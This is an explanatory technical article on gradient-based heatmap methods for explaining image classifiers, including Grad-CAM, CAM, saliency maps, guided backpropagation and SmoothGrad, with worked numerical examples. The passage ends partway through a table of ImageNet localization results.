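# Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM: explaining image classifiers with gradients at internal feature maps

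## Feature maps, gradients and heatmaps

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM explain the output of an image classifier. Each takes a trained network, an image and a class such as "dog", and produces a heatmap, a coloured layer over the image whose warm areas mark the regions that supported the class. A late layer of the network computes grids of numbers, and the methods multiply each grid by a weight and add the results. They derive the weights from gradients, which measure how the network's output for the class responds to small changes in those numbers. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the approach. Grad-CAM++ followed in 2017 and XGrad-CAM in 2020, each with its own rule for the weights.

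Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on heatmaps of this family and give their common form:

heatmap = h(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + … )

Here Aᵏ is the k-th grid, αₖ is its weight for the chosen class, and h is usually a function that sets negative values to zero. An older line of work, starting with *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), takes the gradient with respect to the image's pixels instead. Much of the debate about Grad-CAM and its successors is about whether, and why, taking the gradient inside the network gives a better explanation.

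All three methods come from the years when convolutional networks were the standard tool for images. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), dates that period to roughly 2012 to 2020, with transformers taking over from 2021.

### From pixels to feature maps

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) described VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of learned weights. Each of its input grids measures 224 by 224.

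A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. A filter is a block of weights, 3 by 3 positions in VGG-16 and as deep as the number of incoming grids, so a filter in the first layer has 27 weights. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products, together with a constant, the bias. It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the step without the bias as

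f(i, j, k) = max(wₖ · x(i, j), 0)

where x(i, j) is the patch of input around row i and column j, and wₖ holds the weights of filter k. The resulting number is an activation. The whole grid of activations that one filter produces is a feature map, and each of the parallel grids in a layer is a channel. The photograph has three channels; the last convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 512.

Training sets a filter's weights, so nobody decides in advance what it responds to. The Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* give edges and blotches of colour as typical patterns for the first layer, and honeycomb or wheel-like patterns for higher layers.

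The late maps are coarse because of pooling. The convolutions in VGG-16 preserve the size of the grid, but a max-pooling layer between blocks keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 window, which halves the height and width. Four such layers come before the last block, so the grid shrinks from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and then 14 cells a side.

The late maps still preserve rough position. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that convolution is equivariant to translation, which means that shifting the image shifts the output correspondingly. A dog in the upper left of the photograph therefore produces activations in the upper left of the late maps. If the dog moves 16 pixels to the right, its pattern in a 14 by 14 map moves one cell to the right, apart from effects at the borders.

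### From feature maps to class scores

After its last block, VGG-16 pools its 512 feature maps once more, to 7 by 7, and flattens them into a list of 25,088 numbers. Three fully connected layers follow. Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs, with a separate learned weight for each input. The first of these layers has 4,096 outputs and so about 103 million weights, roughly three quarters of all the parameters in the network. Because each weight is specific to a position as well as a channel, an activation in the top left corner of a map can raise an output while the same activation in the bottom right corner lowers it.

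The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one for each class. A softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Selvaraju and colleagues differentiate a class's score rather than its probability. The probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen, so the gradient of the probability mixes evidence for "dog" with evidence against the other classes.

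Lin and colleagues proposed a simpler ending for a classifier, in which global average pooling replaces each feature map with the mean of its values. Their last layer has one map per class, and the mean of each map goes straight into the softmax. Every position in a map has the same fixed weight, so the score does not depend on where in the map a value occurs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, their network misclassified 10.41% of images, compared with 10.88% for the better of two versions with a fully connected layer. Later networks often put one fully connected layer after the pooling, so that each map has a single weight per class.

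### The gradient of a class score

The derivative ∂y/∂A is the rate at which the class score y changes when a single activation A in a feature map alone changes by a small amount. If the derivative is 2, adding 0.01 to the activation adds about 0.02 to the score. The gradient is the collection of all such derivatives. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes them in one backward pass from the score towards the image. The pass gives the internal gradient if it stops at the target layer, the layer whose feature maps are used to make the heatmap, and the pixel gradient if it continues to the image.

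A gradient only describes how a network's score responds to small changes. A network built from convolutions, ReLUs, max-pooling and fully connected layers is piecewise linear, so close to a given image its score is exactly a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Further away, some ReLUs switch on or off and the weights change. A ReLU that is off passes no gradient back, so the derivative with respect to an activation can be zero even where a large change in that activation would change the score. VGG-16 has several ReLUs between its last feature maps and its scores, so the gradient at those maps differs from one image to the next.

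### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose that the target layer has only two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. With the top row before the semicolon, they are

A1 = [4, 0; 0, 0] and A2 = [0, 0; 1, 3].

One fully connected layer without a bias turns these eight numbers into the class score. Since the score is a plain weighted sum, the derivative with respect to each activation is simply its weight:

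G1 = [2, −2; −2, −2] and G2 = [1, −1; 3, −1].

Multiplying each activation by its internal gradient gives the quantity known as gradient times activation.

| Cell | A1 | G1 | A1 × G1 | A2 | G2 | A2 × G2 | Both maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
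| Total | | | 8 | | | 0 | 8 |

The products are 8 at the top left, 3 at the bottom left and −3 at the bottom right. They add up to the class score, 8, because the network computes the score from these same products. A heatmap whose values add up to the score has the property of conservation. Each value can also be checked by setting its activation to zero and measuring how much the score falls. Setting the activation of 4 to zero, for example, lowers the score by 8.

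Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) show in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that in deep ReLU networks without biases, the inputs times their derivatives add up exactly to the score. This is because such a network is piecewise linear and doubling all its inputs doubles the score. VGG-16 has biases, so its products leave out what the biases contribute, and their total can differ from the score.

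The example uses weights that vary by position because the heatmap methods disagree in that case. If the 4 in A1 moved from the top left to the top right, its weight would be −2 instead of 2, and the score would drop from 8 to −8. With global average pooling, the same move would not change the score. All four derivatives within a map would be equal, and multiplying the map by a single number would give its contributions. In the example, a single weight of 2 gives the correct contribution of 8 for A1. But no single number turns A2's activations of 1 and 3 into contributions of 3 and −3, so a method with one channel weight per map must get at least one of those two cells wrong.

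### Location, sensitivity and contribution

People use heatmaps to learn where the object is, what the score is sensitive to, or what contributed to the score. These questions can have different answers, and treating them as the same question has caused a lot of confusion in the literature.

A researcher can mark where an object is in an image by drawing a box around it by hand. Eshghi and colleagues distinguish localization, which is how well a heatmap agrees with such boxes or outlines, from faithfulness, which is whether the highlighted evidence matters to the model's output. If a classifier recognises boats largely by the water around them, a faithful heatmap would cover the water and therefore do badly on localization. Montavon and colleagues describe a study that measured how much a model relied on an object's surroundings by adding up the contributions inside the object's box and those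 outside it. The table in the numerical example contains only facts about the network, not the location of any object, so it can't be used to assess localization.

The gradient by itself measures sensitivity. In the example, its largest value is the 3 at the bottom left of the second map, although the top left cell of the first map contributes far more to the score. The second map also has a gradient of 1 at its top left, where the activation is zero, so a pattern that is missing from the image would raise the score if it appeared there.

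Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map would mark the flowers, since changing those pixels could uncover more of the bird and raise the score for "rooster". But the evidence for a rooster is the red comb and wattle, not the flowers. Montavon and colleagues draw the same contrast using cars, where sensitivity concerns "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contribution concerns "what makes this image a car?"

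A feature contributes to the class score only if it is present and the score responds to it, so its contribution is the product of its activation and gradient. A contribution can also be negative, like the −3 in the example, which is evidence against the class. A map of absolute gradients, which is how Samek and colleagues define sensitivity, could not show that this evidence is negative.

They compared sensitivity with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backward through the network and keeps the total constant from layer to layer. The classifier was GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. For each of 5,040 images, they replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the patches that the heatmap ranked highest. The score fell faster when relevance propagation supplied the ranking. In a photograph of a volcano, the sensitivity map also gave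 large values to empty sky. Because the test removes things that are in the picture, it favors measures of contribution almost by design and puts sensitivity maps at a disadvantage, but it does show that the distinction between sensitivity and contribution has measurable consequences.

Grad-CAM and its successors multiply activations by weights derived from gradients, so they come closer to measuring contribution than sensitivity. How close they come depends on how the weights are calculated. According to Eshghi and colleagues, a weakness of all gradient-based methods is that gradients measure local sensitivity and not necessarily causal contribution.

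### From a coarse grid to a coloured picture

A 14 by 14 heatmap has 196 values for an image of 50,176 pixels. Software has to enlarge, or upsample, the heatmap before laying it over the image. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel an average of the nearest cell values, weighted by how close the cells' centres are to the pixel.

If the contributions from the example, [8, 0; 3, −3], are stretched over a 224 by 224 image, each cell covers 112 by 112 pixels. A pixel at the centre of the top left cell gets 8, a pixel halfway between that centre and the centre of the cell below gets 5.5, and the pixel in the middle of the image gets 2. The 5.5 and the 2 come from interpolation and were not computed by the network. The smooth slopes in published heatmaps also come from interpolation, so they contain no finer information than the grid.

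A colour scale then maps the numbers to colours, commonly with red for high values, and the software blends the result with the photograph. The blend is a pixel-by-pixel weighted sum of the two images, which Birchfield (2026) writes as a·α + b·β + γ in *Introduction to Computer Vision*. Before applying the colours, most implementations set negative values to zero and rescale the rest so that the largest becomes full red. In the example, the bottom right cell, at −3, would then look the same as the top right cell, which contributed nothing. The rescaling also hides the size of the score, so a confident prediction and an uncertain one can produce identical pictures, because red means only "highest in this image".

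The overlay rests on the assumption that each cell of the map represents the pixels beneath it. In VGG-16, each cell of a 14 by 14 map lies over a square of 16 by 16 pixels but draws on a much larger part of the image. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two consecutive 3 by 3 convolutions cover a 5 by 5 area and three cover 7 by 7. Each pooling layer also doubles the reach of every convolution after it, so a cell in the last block draws on 196 by 196 pixels. The square beneath the cell is at the centre of this area but makes up less than one per cent of it. A cell over a patch of grass may therefore be activated by a dog's ear eighty pixels away. Later experiments have tested how much the assumption distorts a heatmap.

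## Pixel gradients, 2013 to 2017, and the case for a deeper layer

Grad-CAM was a response to methods that carry the backward pass all the way to the image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* begins with a linear classifier, whose score for an image I is S(I) = w · I + b. Here the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. Close to a particular image, the score of a deep network has the same form, with the pixel gradient as w. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel c. The saliency map keeps the largest in absolute value:

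M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S/∂I(i, j, c)|

The paper's own examples are averages over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

Taking the absolute value of the gradient hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that it still gives clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggest that the sign depends on the setting, since a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. For handwritten digits that are always white, the sign carries information about the class.

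### Three ways back through a ReLU

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used deconvolution to see what a network's intermediate layers respond to. The method keeps one activation in a high layer, sets the others to zero and runs the layers in reverse down to the image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* shows that this reverse pass is the same as backpropagation except at the ReLUs. The two methods treat convolutional layers identically, and in max-pooling both send the signal back to the position that held the maximum.

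Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two ReLU rules and named the result guided backpropagation. Their network had no max-pooling, so it recorded no positions of maxima. Without these positions, deconvolution produced no recognisable structure from the higher layers, but guided backpropagation still worked.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) puts all three rules in one notation. Let y be the number that enters a ReLU on the forward pass, R the derivative that reaches the ReLU from the layer above on the backward pass, and T the value passed to the layer below. 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

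Saliency map: T = R · 1(y > 0)

Deconvolution: T = R · 1(R > 0)

Guided backpropagation: T = R · 1(y > 0) · 1(R > 0)

The second feature map in the numerical example, A2, contains every combination of signs. We assume a ReLU produced it, so its zeros come from negative inputs.

| Cell of A2 | Activation | Derivative from above | Saliency map | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
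| Top left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvolution passes back the 1 at the top left even though the pattern is missing from the image. Guided backpropagation drops the −1 at the bottom right, which belongs to the largest activation in the map and lowers the score by 3. Neither method computes a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, but both gave users a much sharper picture.

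### Multiplying by the input, and averaging over noise

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel value x by its derivative, x · ∂S/∂x. This turns sensitivity into contribution, as gradient times activation does inside the network. Smilkov and colleagues describe two drawbacks of using it at the pixels. If black is encoded as 0, a black ball on a white background can never appear in the heatmap, however much the classifier relies on it. An edge in the photograph can also produce an edge in the heatmap where the gradient has none, so some of the heatmap's sharpness comes from the photograph itself.

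Their own method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image several times and averages the resulting maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + εᵢ), for i = 1 to n

Each εᵢ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For Inception v3, a convolutional classifier, a σ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and increasing the number of samples beyond 50 made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and, having no ground truth to measure against, judged by eye that the averaged maps were more coherent than the plain ones.

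According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), the averaging also adds some noise to the map, because some of the noisy samples fall outside the range of valid inputs. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) lists NoiseGrad and FusionGrad as later methods that also use added noise to remove noise from the map.

### Why the maps look like noise

A plain saliency map usually shows scattered specks, loosely concentrated around the object. Smilkov and colleagues consider several explanations. The specks may be accurate, if the network really depends on scattered pixels. The score may be saturated, so that a feature with a large overall effect has a small derivative at this image. Or the derivatives may fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image, making their values at any one image largely accidental.

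Smilkov and colleagues favour the last explanation and give an example. They moved in a straight line from an image to a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for red, green and blue changed substantially. The fact that averaging helps also supports this explanation, although they concede that it may help for other reasons.

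In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues worked out how such fluctuation grows with depth while studying why very deep networks are hard to train. In their simplest experiment, they used networks with one number as input and 200 ReLUs per layer, and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, where each value is unrelated to the next.

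The reason lies in the paths through the network. A path runs from a neuron to the output through one ReLU in each layer, and the gradient is the sum, over all paths whose ReLUs are on, of the product of the weights along the path. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the ReLUs in each layer are on for any given input, and a quarter are on for both of two given inputs. Of the paths that are active for the first input, each layer then leaves only half active for the second as well. When the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so only the shared paths make the two gradients alike. If L layers separate the neuron from the output, the correlation between the gradients at the two inputs is

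plain network: 1/2ᴸ

In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its own input, so the signal can also skip the block. Each layer now multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance by 1 + ½, which gives

residual network: (3/4)ᴸ

At 10 layers that is 0.056, compared with 0.001 for the plain network. Actual residual networks also use batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer to a standard mean and spread, and some multiply the output of each block by a constant β. The decay is then much slower:

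residual network with batch normalization: about 1/(β√L)

For 100 layers, the model predicts a correlation of 0.1 when β is 1 and 0.7 when β is 0.1. In a plain network of the same depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

These results don't settle why saliency maps are noisy. The proofs cover fully connected networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks of up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, but also before training, and they expect training to reduce the effect. They also measured the correlation between gradients at two different inputs, whereas a viewer who calls a map noisy is comparing neighbouring pixels in one image. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) blame shattered gradients for the "white noise" appearance of pixel maps, which is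 a plausible inference.

Depth can't be the only cause. Nie and colleagues prove that in an untrained network with a single convolutional layer and many filters, the saliency map is already approximately Gaussian noise because the weights are random.

### Why "cat" and "dog" look nearly alike

The chain rule splits the pixel gradient for a class c into two factors, summed over all the activations A in the target layer:

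∂S_c/∂x = Σ (∂S_c/∂A) · (∂A/∂x)

The first factor is the internal gradient, which depends on the class. The second describes how the pixels affect the activations. It is the same for every class because the image alone determines which ReLUs are on and which positions max-pooling selects. In VGG-16, the gradients for "cat" and "dog" are therefore processed in the same way as they pass back from the last feature maps through thirteen convolutional layers. If this shared factor is erratic, the maps for both classes will be too.

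Selvaraju and colleagues go further and call pixel-space visualizations for different classes "nearly identical", naming saliency maps, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Their example, a pair of maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog, comes from guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two maps. Plain saliency maps differed far more between classes than maps from deconvolution or guided backpropagation did, so "nearly identical" is numerically wrong for the plain gradient.

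It may still be a fair description of what a viewer sees, because two patterns of random specks can look much the same even when they are far apart numerically. Nie and colleagues also found the large distances in an untrained VGG-16, whose outputs don't correspond to any objects. A large distance therefore shows that the map depends on the class, but not that the highlighted area moves from the cat to the dog.

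A more damaging explanation of guided backpropagation's output is that the method approximately redraws the image regardless of the class. In an untrained convolutional layer with many random filters, the filters that respond positively to a small patch of the image resemble that patch on average. Guided backpropagation discards the negative derivatives, so it adds these filters with only positive weights, and their sum is approximately the patch. The same happens at every patch. The plain gradient keeps the signs, so the filters cancel out into noise. With 3 by 3 filters over three colour channels, about a thousand are enough to redraw the image with an error below 0.1. Deconvolution also redraws the image if the network contains max-pooling.

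In a trained network, guided backpropagation copies the image only partially. Filters that detect edges, for example, block patches without edges, so the result is clean outlines on an empty background. Nie and colleagues argue that the class still matters little in VGG-16, because the units in the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions of weights and so send nearly the same picture back to the image. This part of the argument is an approximation, not a theorem, and the supporting histograms cover only two units.

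In an experiment that supports this conclusion, researchers altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a fur hat. The saliency map changed greatly, but the guided map hardly changed. The crisp outlines in a guided map therefore come largely from the photograph and would appear for almost any class.

### The argument for an internal layer

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layers because deeper layers capture higher-level visual content, and convolutional layers keep spatial information that fully connected layers lose. They expected these layers to offer the best compromise between the two. Some parts of this brief argument are better supported than others.

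By the chain rule, stopping at the target layer removes the class-independent factor ∂A/∂x, and with it most of the nonlinear layers. VGG-16 has 15 ReLU layers between the pixels and the score, only two of which come after the last feature maps. If the formula for plain networks applied, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs would be 1/32,768 at the pixels and 1/4 at the feature maps. VGG-16 is neither random nor fully connected, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. Gradients provably fluctuate less near the output in random networks, and the experiments on CIFAR-10 agree. It is only plausible that the remaining gradient of a trained classifier is a better guide to its decision.

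A pixel's brightness means little by itself, since the same grey can belong to a dog or a pavement. But if a unit in a late layer responds to dogs' ears, the derivative of the class score with respect to that unit's activation describes how the score depends on ears. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that late units respond to class-specific content, "say object parts", and cite earlier work for the general claim about deep layers, but they don't measure what the units in their own networks respond to. If a unit responds to both ears and some kinds of leaf, its derivative is harder to interpret.

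Rough position survives because convolution is equivariant to translation, but this doesn't guarantee that the pixels directly beneath a cell caused its activation. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps from successive layers for one category, "tiger cat", and found that the deepest convolutional layers usually gave the best-looking ones. This supports choosing a late layer, but the comparison was made by eye and didn't separate the effect of position from that of the units' content.

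Finally, an activation indicates whether a feature is present, which a pixel value can't do. A pixel value of 0 means black, or the average colour of the training images if the software subtracts that average first, as it did for *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. An activation of 0 after a ReLU means that the filter's pattern did not reach its threshold at that position. Multiplying the gradient by the activation therefore removes absent features, whereas multiplying it by the pixel value can remove a black ball that is in the image.

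### What the deeper layer costs

The most visible drawback is the coarse resolution. Selvaraju and colleagues note that their heatmap can locate the cat but can't show why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind. Their remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, which recovers details such as stripes and ears. But if guided backpropagation largely reproduces the photograph, the stripes' presence in the result is weak evidence that the network used them.

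The user also has to choose a layer, which a pixel gradient doesn't require, and the choice changes the explanation. In a 200-layer residual network, Selvaraju and colleagues saw small changes between most adjacent layers and larger ones wherever the network reduces the size of its feature maps.

A less obvious drawback is that the heatmap contains no information about how the pixels produced the activations. Suppose two networks have the same layers above the target layer, and different lower layers that produce the same feature maps for some image. All methods of this kind give the two networks identical heatmaps for that image, even if one computed an activation from the dog's fur and the other from the grass around it. These methods leave out the factor ∂A/∂x, which made the pixel gradient noisy but could also distinguish the two networks.

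### Activations as a rival explanation

Grad-CAM differs from a saliency map in two ways. It takes the derivative with respect to an internal layer instead of the pixels, and it multiplies by the activations, while a saliency map uses the gradient alone. If Grad-CAM does better, either difference could be the reason.

The numerical example shows how much the activations can do. Applying the saliency rule at the target layer, with the largest absolute derivative in each cell and no activations, gives

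[2, 2; 3, 2]

This is nearly uniform and has its maximum at the bottom left. Adding the two feature maps without any gradient gives

[4, 0; 1, 3]

The maximum is now at the top left, as in the true contributions, [8, 0; 3, −3]. So the activations alone find the most important cell, which the gradients alone miss. But the sum of the activations would be the same for every class, and it makes the bottom right cell look like strong support for the class when that cell counts against it.

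In one kind of network the division of labour is exact. Draelos and Carin consider networks that end in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, for which class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, was designed. If w is the weight of a feature map for the class and Z the number of cells in the map, the internal gradient is

∂S/∂A = w/Z

in every cell and for every image. This gradient can't be noisy, because it doesn't depend on the image at all. Any detail that is specific to the image, such as a warm area in the shape of a dog, must come from the activations. The gradient accounts for the difference between the "cat" heatmap and the "dog" heatmap.

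A fairer test of the layer's effect would compare gradient times input at the pixels with gradient times activation at the target layer, or compare the two gradients alone. Even the first comparison is imperfect, because a zero pixel value means something different from a zero activation.

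## From CAM to Grad-CAM, 2015 to 2017

Grad-CAM grew out of the class activation map (CAM), a heatmap that can be computed without a backward pass. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) introduced CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* for networks that end in global average pooling and one fully connected layer. In these networks, each feature map has a single learned weight per class, and CAM multiplies each map by its weight and adds up the results. Grad-CAM uses the gradient to find comparable weights in networks that end differently.

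### Exchanging two sums

Let Aᵏ(i, j) be the activation in row i and column j of the k-th feature map, wₖ the weight of that map for the chosen class, and Z the number of cells in a map. The network averages each map and adds up the weighted averages to get the class score:

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏ(i, j)

The order of the additions makes no difference to the total. Adding over the maps first and over the cells afterwards gives

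S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aᵏ(i, j)

M is the class activation map. Each of its values is Z times one cell's contribution to the score, so the mean of M equals the score if the last layer has no bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on classification.

Suppose the two feature maps from the numerical example, A1 = [4, 0; 0, 0] and A2 = [0, 0; 1, 3], belong to a network of this kind, with weights of 3 and −1. Both maps have a mean of 1, so the score is 3 − 1 = 2. The class activation map is 3·A1 − A2 = [12, 0; −1, −3], and its mean is also 2.

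### Altering and retraining the network

CAM requires a single weight for each feature map and class, with nothing nonlinear between the maps' averages and the class score. VGG-16's three fully connected layers meet neither condition, so the network has no weight wₖ to use in CAM's formula.

Zhou and colleagues therefore removed these layers. They also removed the last max-pooling layer to keep the grid at 14 by 14 cells. They replaced them with a new convolutional layer with 1,024 feature maps, global average pooling and a single fully connected layer, then trained the altered network further on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. GoogLeNet already ends in global average pooling, but they also removed several of its late layers to get a finer grid.

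The changes made classification worse. The share of validation images for which the network's first choice was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG-16 and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet, an older and smaller network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers lowered it to 44.9%.

A heatmap from the altered VGG-16 explains why that network called a photograph "dog", not why the original did. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that some networks can't use the new final layers, such as those that write captions or answer questions about an image.

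### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM leaves the network as it is. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a class and a target layer, normally the last convolutional layer. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps Aᵏ and the class score y, before the softmax.
2. Set the gradient to 1 for the chosen class and to 0 for all others, and backpropagate as far as the target layer. This gives the derivative ∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j) for every cell of every map.
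3. Average the derivatives over each map to get its channel weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j).
4. Multiply each map by its channel weight and add the results: Σₖ αₖAᵏ.
5. Apply a ReLU to the sum.
6. Upsample the result to the size of the image.

The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. For VGG-16, step 3 reduces 100,352 derivatives (512 maps of 196 cells) to 512 channel weights. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a channel weight as a "partial linearization" of the layers above the target layer. A full linearization would keep a separate weight for each cell.

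In the numerical example, where the derivatives are G1 = [2, −2; −2, −2] and G2 = [1, −1; 3, −1], the channel weights are

α₁ = (2 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = −1

α₂ = (1 − 1 + 3 − 1)/4 = 0.5

| Cell | True contribution | Weighted sum, −A1 + 0.5·A2 | Grad-CAM, after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | −3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
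| Total | 8 | −2 | 2 |

The heatmap is [0, 0; 0.5, 1.5]. It is zero at the top left cell, which accounts for the whole score of 8, and highest at the bottom right, where the activation lowers the score by 3. A1 gets a negative weight because three of its four derivatives are negative, but A1 is zero in those three cells, so they contribute nothing to the score. The derivatives in this example vary strongly within a map, and researchers have since disagreed about how much such variation matters in practice.

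### The same result as CAM, up to a constant

On the architecture that CAM requires, the derivatives don't vary within a map and averaging them loses nothing. Write Fₖ for the mean of map k, so that the score is y = Σₖ wₖFₖ. Raising a single activation by 1 raises the mean of its map by 1/Z, so the chain rule gives

∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j) = (∂y/∂Fₖ) · (∂Fₖ/∂Aᵏ(i, j)) = wₖ · 1/Z

This is the same number for all Z cells, and therefore also their average:

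αₖ = wₖ/Z

The weighted sum in step 4 is CAM's heatmap divided by Z. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes this factor. With the weights of 3 and −1 from above, the channel weights are 0.75 and −0.25, and the weighted sum is [3, 0; −0.25, −0.75]. Its values add up to the class score of 2, so Grad-CAM satisfies conservation here until the ReLU removes the negative values. CAM has no ReLU, and Selvaraju and colleagues name this as the one exception to the equivalence in their short 2016 paper.

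The proof shows that Grad-CAM includes CAM as a special case, but not that averaging is right for a network like VGG-16, where the derivatives within a map differ. For those networks, the support comes from experiments. In one, Selvaraju and colleagues took the largest derivative in each map instead of the average, and the heatmaps located objects slightly less well. They suggest that noise affects a maximum more than an average.

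### The late layer, the ReLU and negated gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer partly because cells in earlier layers draw on smaller parts of the image and respond to more local patterns. In a 200-layer residual network, heatmaps from the last layer and from other blocks with the same grid size located a cat and a dog correctly. Heatmaps from earlier blocks, which have finer grids, failed to locate the animals.

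Grad-CAM applies a ReLU so that the heatmap shows only what supports the class. The Grad-CAM paper argues that negative values probably belong to other categories in the image. It also describes positive values as marking pixels whose intensity should increase to raise the score, but this doesn't fit the formula. A positive cell means that the weighted activations in it add up to a positive number. The calculation stops at the target layer, so it can't show whether brighter or darker pixels would raise those activations.

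The negative values have a use of their own. If the sign of every derivative is reversed before averaging, the channel weights become

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ −∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j)

and the ReLU then keeps exactly the cells that it would otherwise remove. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation. Removing what is in the highlighted regions should make the network more confident in the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, one would expect the counterfactual heatmap for "cat" to mark the dog.

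In the numerical example, the reversed weights are 1 and −0.5, and the heatmap after the ReLU is [4, 0; 0, 0]. It marks the top left cell for removal, although removing that cell would lower the score from 8 to 0. Any error in the channel weights therefore appears in both heatmaps, as missing support in the ordinary one and false opposition in the reversed one.

The sign of a channel weight can also help explain a prediction without a heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes and used an existing technique to name its units after the concepts they respond to. They then listed the names of the five maps with the highest channel weights and the five with the lowest. For a bookshop, the names with high weights included "book" and "shelf", and those with low weights included "sky", "road", "water" and "car". In one failure case, the heatmap for the prediction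 "elevator door" covered the door, but the list included no door units because those units had not matched the concept closely enough to receive the name.

### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the upsampled heatmap by a guided backpropagation map. The product is zero wherever the heatmap is zero, so Grad-CAM determines where the result appears, and guided backpropagation determines its fine detail. Replacing guided backpropagation with deconvolution gave similar results, but with visible artifacts.

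Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM rather than the plain heatmap in both of their studies with crowd workers. Those results are weaker evidence about Grad-CAM itself than readers often assume, particularly because Guided Grad-CAM later did badly in tests that randomised a network's weights.

### Locating objects in ImageNet photographs

The localization part of the ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC) requires a class and a box around the object. An answer counts as an error if either is wrong. To get a box from a heatmap, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the pixels above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. None of the networks were trained on boxes.

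The table combines their results with those of Zhou and colleagues. Each entry gives the top-1 error, where only the network's highest-scoring class can count as correct, followed by the top-5 error, where any of its five highest-scoring classes can.

| Network | Pixel gradients (Zhou and colleagues) | CAM on the altered network (Zhou and colleagues) | Grad-CAM (Selvaraju and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
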